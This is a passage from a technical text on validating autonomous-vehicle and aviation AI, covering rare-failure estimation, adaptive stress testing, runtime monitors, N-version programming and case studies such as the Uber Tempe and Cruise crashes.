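Suppose a team expects trouble in rain and runs 3 million simulated encounters, half of them in clear daylight, nearly all the rest in rain, and only 1 in 100,000 in low sun. Rain produces about 150 misses with a weight of 0.18 each, and clear daylight produces one or two with a weight of 1.8 each. The estimated rate is about 1 miss in 100,000, which is just within the detector's limit. The true rate is eleven times higher, even though the standard error calculated from the results is only about 10%.

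The problem is the 30 or so runs in low sun, which have a 74% chance of containing no misses. If one of them does contain a miss, it counts as 1,000 misses, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 3,000, three times the true rate. The average over many such studies would be correct, but the team does only one, and the usual standard error doesn't account for a heavily weighted miss that is absent from the sample.

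The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ is above zero wherever a failure can happen. A simulator that has no low sun doesn't meet this condition, and no amount of testing will help. In practice, $q$ must be well above zero in these places, so testers need some idea of where the failures are before they start.

### Adaptive stress testing

Search algorithms can supply that idea. Almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough (an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment), so finding some failure is of limited use. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely one:

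$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the random input at that step, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next move. $E$ is the set of states that count as failures.

Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian if they leap sideways into the road, which has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening. It also hits them if they walk out normally (1 in 100) from behind a van (1 in 10) in low sun (1 in 100), which has a combined chance of 1 in 100,000. The second path is the one to report because it is ten times as likely, even though it needs three things to happen.

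The algorithm finds such paths by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. It receives a large fixed reward for a run that ends in failure. For any other run, it receives a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the parties, so near misses score better than distant ones. Each step before the end adds the logarithm of its probability to the score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the algorithm has found a failure, it can raise its score only by finding a more likely one.

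Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The US aviation authority had supplied the software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. The search therefore controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the pilots flew. To return to an earlier moment, it replayed the same seeds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that the simulator, with its sensor, aircraft and pilot models, was too complicated to control in every detail.

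A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, found a near collision in 18 of them. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds one pilot took to react to the first instruction. That pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. The collision avoidance software reversed its advice, but the pilot needed time to react to the new instruction too, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter.

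The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then chose the pilots' moves to bring one about. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether no near collision was possible or the algorithm had failed to find it. The failure rates for ACAS X came from separate large simulations without a search. In the largest, with 75 million encounters, ACAS X had about 3.6 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with about 4.4 for the older system, TCAS.

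The most likely failure path may also account for little of the total risk. If one path has a probability of one in a million and a thousand others have a probability of one in ten million each, a failure along one of the others is a hundred times more likely.

A variant of the method may suit a retrained pedestrian detector. It runs the old and new systems side by side with the same seeds and rewards the search only for failures that occur in the new system but not the old one. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. It can't show that an update is harmless, but it searches directly for new failures that earlier test results can't rule out.

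### Adversarial traffic with known odds

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues train an adversary and still estimate a failure rate. In their simulator, the surrounding cars drive as cars do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the car posing the greatest danger makes a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in.

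Because that probability is known, the weight can be calculated. If a normal driver would cut in at that moment with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises this to 1 in 10, a run in which the car cuts in gets a weight of 0.001. Weights from successive moments are multiplied together. The network interferes rarely because, if it interfered with every car at every step, these products would vary so much that the estimate would be useless.

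Training such a network is hard because traffic is rarely dangerous. Feng and colleagues discarded every time step that a danger measure rated as uncritical and joined the rest. In a preliminary experiment, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remainder learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

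The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
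| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the adversary made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent but reduced the simulation needed by a factor of only 2,100. The crashes had very unequal weights, so about 290 of them provided only as much information as 30 crashes in normal traffic.

For this setting, the researchers checked the result against 234 million simulated runs in normal traffic. The weighted crash rate and the types and speeds of crashes matched those in the normal runs, within the precision of the comparison. That precision is modest, because a crash rate of 1.58 in ten million implies only about 37 crashes in the normal runs.

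In one version, the network learned from traffic that it controlled. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate.

The largest speed-ups come from the two test tracks, where a real car with open-source driving software shared the road with virtual traffic. These speed-ups are also the hardest to check. Nobody could drive 25 million tests in normal traffic on a track, so that figure is calculated, and there was no long normal run to compare with. With only 156 tests, the sample could easily have missed a rare crash with a heavy weight.

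Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left weather for future work. Testing the pedestrian detector would require adding pedestrians, lighting and camera effects, each with realistic probabilities.

### Newer work and learned simulators

Reinforcement learning remains the usual tool for such searches. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures. It also notes that reinforcement learning often has sparse rewards, because an algorithm rewarded only for crashes gets little feedback. It addresses this with a risk field, a measure of danger that gives the algorithm feedback throughout a run.

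Learned world models replace the simulator itself with a network that has learned from recorded driving to predict what the cameras will show next, given what the car does. The British company Wayve presented one, GAIA-2, in March 2025. A world model can produce glare or wet asphalt without anyone programming how light behaves, which could help with the conditions where the detector is weakest.

Measuring a failure rate with a world model is harder, because importance sampling needs the real probability of each scenario, and a network that generates convincing video doesn't readily provide it. The training recordings also contain few crashes, so the model has little data on the situations that matter most. If a simulated pedestrian walks behind a parked van and never comes out, and the detector then reports an empty road, the tester has to work out whether the world model or the detector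 was wrong. The 2026 risk-field paper mentions promising results from methods based on world models, but they are for driving safely on highways, not for measuring how often a car crashes.

### Which methods give a failure rate

| Method | What it produces | What it means if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation in real proportions | A failure rate | The rate is below the limit from the rule of three |
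| Importance sampling, including Feng and colleagues' traffic | A failure rate, if $q$ covers every dangerous region well | Little, if $q$ may have neglected a region |
| Multilevel splitting | A failure rate | Failures are very rare, or the runs missed one kind |
| Adaptive stress testing | Likely examples of failure | The search may have missed them |
| Falsification (a search for any failure, however unlikely) | Examples of failure | The search may have missed them |
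| A regular grid of scenarios | Examples, and a rate only if someone adds weights | The system is safe at the grid points |

The two groups are most useful in sequence. If the team that worried about rain had run a stress test first, it would probably have come across low sun and given it a larger share of its 3 million runs.

### Whether simulated failures are real

Every rate in that table is for simulated driving. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as an estimate from their normal simulated traffic. They also argue that this traffic represents the real world because it comes from recorded driving, but that claim needs separate evidence.

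Running more simulations makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If the detector misses 1% of simulated pedestrians in low sun but 3% of real ones, the simulation gives a total of $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ when the true total is $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$.

Simulated images are an obvious concern when testing a camera system. An article in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that simulations can be poor at reproducing complex road layouts, traffic behaviour, weather and materials, and that sensor models need improvement. To test the images, engineers can photograph a scene with a pedestrian, rebuild it in the simulator and check whether the detector finds the pedestrian in both versions. They can learn more this way than by judging whether the images look real to a person, which is a poor test.

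The behaviour of other people is even harder to simulate, and the simulation in the ACAS X study both missed realistic failures and produced unlikely ones. Its sensors had no noise and its pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find a near collision caused by a wrong altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the advice. The simulated pilots could also steer against an instruction until the delay was over, which real pilots don't normally do, and several of the near collisions depended on this.

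Search makes flaws in the simulator more prominent, because the algorithm finds failures caused by the simulator as readily as those caused by the car. If simulated pedestrians occasionally sink into the road up to their knees, the search may return a long list of failures involving these pedestrians. Someone has to check the examples before anyone retrains the network on them.

Engineers can check a simulator by restaging its failures on a test track with a dummy. If 40 out of 50 happen there too, the simulator is a good tool for finding faults. Using track tests to confirm a low failure rate is less informative. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 run in 100 ends in one. Restaging simulated failures doesn't reveal the real failures that the simulator leaves out. To find those, engineers have to check whether the simulator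 reproduces near misses recorded on the road.

Feng and colleagues' track tests lie between the two. The car, its computer and its brakes were real, so the delays and braking distances were real too. The other vehicles existed only in software, so the tests are weak evidence of how well real sensors would detect them.

### The UN's rules on credible simulation

The UN rules for automated cars accept simulation as evidence alongside track tests and road trials. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers who use virtual test environments must validate them. UN News (2026) describes the credibility criteria as strict. The UN's earlier guidelines for validating automated driving divided credibility into five properties, and the table shows how they apply to the pedestrian detector.

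| Property | Question | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator do, and what are the risks of relying on it? | Can it produce low sun? |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce measured data? | Does the simulated car stop where the real one does? |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Do the results stay the same with a shorter time step? |
| Usability | What training do its users need, and how well does the company manage its use? | Can a second team repeat the result? |
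| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this assessment and these operating conditions? | Has anyone checked its glare, or only its braking? |

These are questions rather than thresholds, and a simulator can pass for one use and fail for another. A June 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) for the rules' second text, the global technical regulation, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For the detector, an assessor who read "not validated for glare" in such a document would know that the low-sun figure needs other evidence.

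Regulators are still working out how to judge simulation results. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records progress in March on a guidance document for interpreting the UN rules. The EU's own law on automated driving, also on EUR-Lex, includes scenario parameters and criteria for assessing results from virtual tools. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has written technical guidance on that assessment.

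The UN is also discussing whether virtual tests may replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues. The margins may be the most difficult, since in the low-sun example a single wrong miss rate would have required a margin of almost a factor of three.

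## Catching failures while the system runs

Testing before release can't find every failure, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the AI during operation and can trigger a safe fallback. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the monitor detects the failures the AI makes, and does so early enough to respond, such as while a car can still stop.

### A simple component watching a complex one

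The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting program. Engineers have a fast program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program reorder a list, but not add, delete or change items, and then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever faults the fast program contains.

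A car can't check its detector this way, because it has no correct answer on board to compare with the detector's output. In control systems, the monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the system carried out the next command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the second can handle.

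In a braking car, one cycle could run as follows:

1. The network reports no pedestrian, and the driving software asks to hold its speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the car will be one cycle later.
3. It checks whether the fallback could still stop the car from there before the nearest obstacle.
4. If it could, the car continues. If not, the monitor overrides the driving software and brakes.
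5. The driving software gets control back only after the car has stopped or the path has stayed clear for a set time. Otherwise the two might keep taking over from each other.

The safe state depends on the system. An infusion pump can stop and alert a nurse. A car can stop, slow down or alert the driver, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and drivers don't always take over in time. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

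Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both always run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault on an agreed list. A deadline watchdog handles cases where the network produces no output.

### The last moment to switch

In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Full braking takes 12.1 metres. If the fallback uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, it might need 100 milliseconds for a scan, 40 to process it and 200 to build up brake pressure. The car covers another 4.7 metres in that time, so the system must switch to the fallback while the car is still at least 16.8 metres from the pedestrian. That leaves the network about 230 milliseconds to detect the pedestrian before the fallback has to take over.

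At ten images a second, the monitor can wait for two images and the car still stops about 40 centimetres short of the pedestrian. The car hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h if the monitor waits for three images, and at 28 km/h if it waits for five. But waiting for more images is the easiest way to avoid false alarms, so every monitor designer has to balance fewer false alarms against later braking.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, turn this calculation into a speed limit. Their monitor runs an older, hand-written lidar algorithm that groups laser points into obstacles. It doesn't try to tell a pedestrian from a post, since a car has to avoid both. Because the algorithm follows fixed geometric rules, engineers can work out which obstacles it will always detect. In a simplified example, an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ is certain to be detected if

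$$y \ge mx + c$$

where $m$ and $c$ depend on the lidar. If $D$ is the distance at which detection is certain, $t$ the fallback's delay and $a$ the braking deceleration, the car can stop in time at any speed $v$ for which

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D$$

If $m$ is 0.02 and $c$ is 0.1 metres, the algorithm detects a standing adult from 80 metres away, but it detects a person lying in the road, 30 centimetres high, from only 10 metres. With the delay and braking figures above, the car would have to stay below 37 km/h to stop for the person lying down. SMIRK's requirements did not cover people lying in the road.

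The guarantee holds only if data between the parts always arrives intact and on time, as Bansal and colleagues assume. No detection range helps when someone steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead. Their choice of task is well founded, because in all four fatal crashes for which they had public investigation reports, the driving software had missed or ignored an obstacle in the car's path.

### Kinds of check

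A lidar monitor compares one sensor's readings with another's. Other monitors check only the network's input or output, which takes fewer resources but misses more failures.

| Check | What raises the alarm | What it can catch | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | An object moves or vanishes in an impossible way | A tracked pedestrian who disappears in glare | A pedestrian the network never found |
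| Sensor disagreement | Lidar or radar reports an obstacle where the network reports none | A person in clothes missing from the training images | A person whom neither sensor picks up |
| Unfamiliar input | The image differs too much from the training data | Snow, if the training images had none | A familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong |
| Stated confidence | The network's score drops below a threshold | A half-hidden person with a wavering score | Confident mistakes |

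Checking confidence scores is the weakest of these methods for catching a missed pedestrian. A detector scores only the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no score to check.

Checks for unfamiliar inputs compare an image, or the network's internal representation of it, with the training data. Researchers usually set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, then report how many familiar ones the check also flags. That figure depends on which unfamiliar images they chose, because telling a road from a kitchen is easier than telling a dry road from a wet one. At ten images a second, even a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

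How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as the check that raises it. SMIRK does not brake when it detects an unfamiliar image. To protect pedestrians, it would have to slow the car down instead.

Plausibility rules fail when an implausible reading is correct. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, so the fault was in the rule its designers chose.

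### What the FAME monitor caught

Yang and Wang tested their simulated detector with a monitor called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), published in October 2025. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language, and software turns it into a small monitoring program. One of their sample rules is

$$G\big((\text{distance} < 30 \wedge \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{confidence} > 0.8)\big)$$

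$G$ means "always" and $F_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". The formula therefore means that whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. The program for the tested rule used less than 0.1% of the computing time the network needed.

The monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures (93.5%) in the difficult scenarios and raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary ones. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%, and up to 3.6% of ordinary runs could cause a false alarm. If each run represented a minute of driving, that would be about two false alarms an hour.

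The 93.5% is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because a run counted as a failure if the detector broke the same rule that the monitor enforced. In one run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. The detector never lost the person, but the run still counted as a failure for the detector and a success for the monitor. The experiment doesn't show how many collisions the monitor would have prevented.

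The monitor missed the two runs in which the network mistook the pedestrian for another object. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". A simulator can check this rule because it stores each object's true identity, but a car on the road would need another sensor to check it, and lidar can't easily distinguish a statue from a person standing still. Bansal and colleagues' approach is to brake for any obstacle in the path, which makes the label unimportant.

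### The danger that remains

A monitored system fails dangerously when the AI fails and the monitor misses it:

$$\lambda_{\text{system}} = \lambda_{\text{AI}} \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{AI fails})$$

FAME missed 2 of 31 failures. If it missed the same share in real use, dangerous failures would become about 15 times rarer. Given the range of 79% to 99% for the detection rate, they could become anywhere from about 5 to more than 100 times rarer.

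The detector in the worked example misses 1 pedestrian in 9,100, eleven times its limit of 1 in 100,000. A fifteenfold reduction would lower the miss rate to about 1 in 141,000, which meets the limit, but a reduction at the lower end of the range would lower it only to about 1 in 42,500, which does not.

This assumes that the fallback always works once the monitor raises the alarm. If a tenth of the alarms come too late to stop the car, the system prevents only 84% of the failures, reducing them by a factor of about six instead of fifteen.

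The condition after the bar in the formula is easy to overlook. Suppose a second camera-based check misses half of all pedestrians in low sun and 0.5% of the rest, for an average of about 1%. Because the network makes 90% of its mistakes in low sun, the two would miss the same person about once in 20,000 encounters. That is 45 times as often as the 1 in 900,000 you would get by multiplying the check's average miss rate by the network's.

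### What false alarms cost

If the car meets a pedestrian in its path once in 100 hours and the network misses 1 in 9,100, a dangerous miss occurs about once in 910,000 hours. A monitor that brakes on a false alarm once every 100 hours would do so about 9,100 times for each dangerous miss. If one in 10,000 of these false alarms injures someone, for example because the car behind can't stop, the monitor will injure almost as many people as it saves.

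Littlewood and Rushby include this in a formula for the total risk per hour:

$$\text{Risk} \le c_1\,(M_1 + F_A P_B) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_B Q_B)$$

The first half of the formula covers missed failures, and the second half covers false alarms. $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the losses from one missed failure and one false alarm. $F_A$ is the AI's failure rate, and $P_B$ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure. $Q_B$ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause false alarms, and $F_B$ is the rate of false alarms if it does. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the rates of misses and false alarms caused by anything the AI and the monitor share, such as a sensor. A false warning about fuel takes the crew a few minutes to check on most flights, but the alarm on Flight 903 could have led to the loss of the aircraft.

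Suppressing alarms is dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could no longer send commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the likely reason was to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

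### Setting thresholds with robustness tests

Robustness tests show where the network starts to fail, which can help engineers decide when a monitor should intervene. In Yang and Wang's procedure, engineers derive rules with explicit limits from a hazard analysis, then stress the detector with difficult scenarios and sensor faults. They loosen a rule if it raises an alarm over something harmless, and tighten it if the network endangers someone without an alarm. They need new scenarios to measure the final alarm rates, because a threshold will look better on the runs used to choose it.

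After finding that the worked-example detector is weak in low sun, its developers could add an alarm that measures how much of the image is overexposed. The alarm would slow the car to a speed at which a separate radar brake can handle every pedestrian. If it detects 95% of low-sun encounters, the total miss rate falls from $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ per encounter, still above the limit of $10^{-5}$. A lower alarm threshold might catch 99% but slow the car on many ordinary sunny days, and the total would still be $1.09 \times 10^{-5}$. Even a perfect glare alarm would only just meet the limit, because rain alone accounts for $0.9 \times 10^{-5}$.

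The developers would therefore have to restrict driving in rain as well, by lowering the speed limit or removing heavy rain from the operational design domain. They can use robustness tests to set the limit. If the car can reliably detect pedestrians in heavy rain only within 20 metres, the stopping formula above gives a maximum speed of 55 km/h, assuming the same delay and dry-road braking. The maximum would be lower on a wet road. The car also needs to recognise heavy rain reliably to apply either restriction.

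### Do the two fail together?

N-version programming is based on the idea that separately built components fail independently. Several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

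Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

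Voting still helped. By the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs would have failed at most about 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been roughly 640-fold. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested one small problem and that their result may not extend to other problems. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' claims were inaccurate. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by other researchers confirmed the main finding.

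Butler and Finelli's example shows why testing can't establish whether programs in very reliable systems fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two programs fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely still show no joint failure. The testers might conclude that the programs are independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

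Neural networks share more sources of error than students do. Developers often train them on the same public images, start from the same pretrained models and copy the same labelling mistakes. An adversarial image made to fool one network often fools others too, and in the experiments on AI agents mentioned earlier, agents built on the same model tended to fail together. This evidence is enough to reject independence as a default assumption, but it doesn't show how often two pedestrian detectors would fail together.

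To measure how often the second detector misses the network's failures, engineers have to collect those failures and count how many it also misses. By the rule of three, showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 requires 300 failures, and the second detector must catch them all. A network that misses 1 in 9,100 encounters would need about 2.7 million encounters to produce that many. A simulator can produce failures faster, but the result applies to the road only if the simulated failures have the same mix of causes as real ones.

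Language models have made code less expensive to write, which has revived interest in N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to generate many versions of a program from one specification. If the same model writes all the versions, its tendencies could be another source of shared mistakes.

### Why a simple monitor supports a stronger claim

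Littlewood and Rushby propose handling shared failures by making the monitor so simple that it may contain no relevant faults. The assessor then estimates the probability that the monitor has any such fault, $P_B$ in the risk formula, instead of how often it fails. Assuming the worst case, in which a flawed monitor misses every failure of the AI, the assessor can bound the risk by multiplying $P_B$ by the AI's failure rate, as in the two-channel timing design described earlier. This doesn't work for two neural networks, because both certainly have faults and the assessor would need to know how often those faults make both fail together.

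Burns and Littlewood think an assessor could put the chance of a flaw below 1 in 1,000 for a simple channel that only has to meet deadlines. Proofs are sometimes wrong, though. Engineers relied on a proof published in 1994 about message delays on a data network for cars, and used it for at least 20 million vehicles before researchers found an error in 2007. Burns and Littlewood say no message would have missed its deadline in that case because of spare capacity.

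The assessor's estimates for the network and the monitor can still be linked. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this problem. Suppose one company built both parts, and the assessor thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, the network's failure rate and the chance of a flawed monitor are both almost zero. If it is careless, the failure rate is 2 in 10,000 and the chance of a flawed monitor is 2 in 1,000. Multiplying the two averages gives 1 in 10 million, but the correct average of the product is twice that, because the bad values occur together.

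The claim of perfection also covers only the rule that the monitor checks, as Flight 903 showed. A lidar monitor can implement its geometric rule flawlessly and still miss a pedestrian who is outside the rule's limits. An assessor has to count such cases in $M_1$, the failures that neither part can prevent. In the worked example, a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed reduces the $F_A P_B$ term to about 1 miss in 9 million encounters. If 1 pedestrian in 200,000 is invisible to both the camera and the lidar, that group accounts for nearly all the remaining danger. A sensor that can detect those people, or a lower speed where they are likely to appear, could then reduce the danger far more than a better proof would.

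## Why systems that pass their tests fail in operation

The systems in this section failed after their developers had judged them ready for public roads or hospital wards. Official reports describe most of the cases in enough detail to show what went wrong and which test might have found it. The cases can't show how often such failures happen, because a case becomes known only when something has gone wrong (fleet-wide crash rates are in the section on failure-free operation). Waymo appears often because it runs a large fleet and has to file public recall reports, so its number of cases here isn't evidence that its cars are worse than others. Several of its cases are still under investigation.

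### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

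The sensors had detected the water, but on faster roads the software could respond to deep water by slowing down without stopping. A test of whether the car recognises floodwater would not have revealed this fault. Engineers would have needed a simulation in which the car approaches impassable water on roads with several different speed limits and passes the test only if it stops.

The recall covers up to 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. If the fault was there from the start, it lay dormant for four years and through most of the 220 million miles in Waymo's safety record. The news agency dpa notes in Rhein-Zeitung's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that Waymo started in sunny places such as Phoenix and later expanded to regions with more difficult weather. That expansion changed the operational profile even where the software stayed the same, which may partly explain why the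 fault took so long to appear.

Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. On the day of the accident, it began using weather controls and altered maps to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

The restriction soon proved too weak. On 20 May, another empty car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta before there was any weather warning. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. On 18 November, cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi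 service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The car also has to recognise when it is about to leave its operating domain, because a citywide forecast can't show that a particular underpass will flood.

### A requirement that left out jaywalkers

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, published its final report in November 2019. Its investigators reconstructed what the software had concluded at each moment:

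| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | "Other" (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | Alternates between moving along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other" | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
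| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

When the system first detected the pedestrian, the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop. Two design choices kept the car from using that margin. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not track her steady movement across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

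When the software recognised the danger, a third choice made it wait one second before acting, to prevent hard braking on false alarms. It could then brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have avoided it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and it hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit as soon as it recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed to between 17 and 25 mph, depending on how fast the brakes responded.

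Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash for the investigators, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Much of the software did what its designers had intended, so this is the kind of failure that Avižienis and colleagues attribute to an inadequate specification. More labelled photographs would hardly have helped, because "bicycle" is a fair label for a person pushing one. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road between intersections would probably have exposed all three choices, if the testers had checked the predicted path and the braking as well as the label.

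On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Investigators have not yet determined whether a requirement was also at fault in this crash. It happened at drop-off time, and NHTSA (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) cites preliminary NTSB findings that the car was travelling at 17 mph as the girl crossed quickly between two cars in a queue. With the delay and braking figures used earlier for the lidar fallback, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from that speed, but less than 3 metres from 10 mph. If she came into view less than 6 metres from the car, a better detector would not have prevented the crash, but a lower speed outside the school might have.

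### A correct reaction to the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The fullest public account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate. The robotaxi braked, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. Its software detected a collision but wrongly located it at the side of the car. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a minor side collision, so it moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again.

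Each function was reasonable on its own. The car braked for a person, detected that it had hit something, and tried to clear the road, as most drivers should after a scrape. But the pullover function relied on the collision detector's output without checking whether anyone was under the car. Individual parts of the system also failed. The detector's output was wrong, and the software didn't recognise the woman's legs in a side camera's recording.

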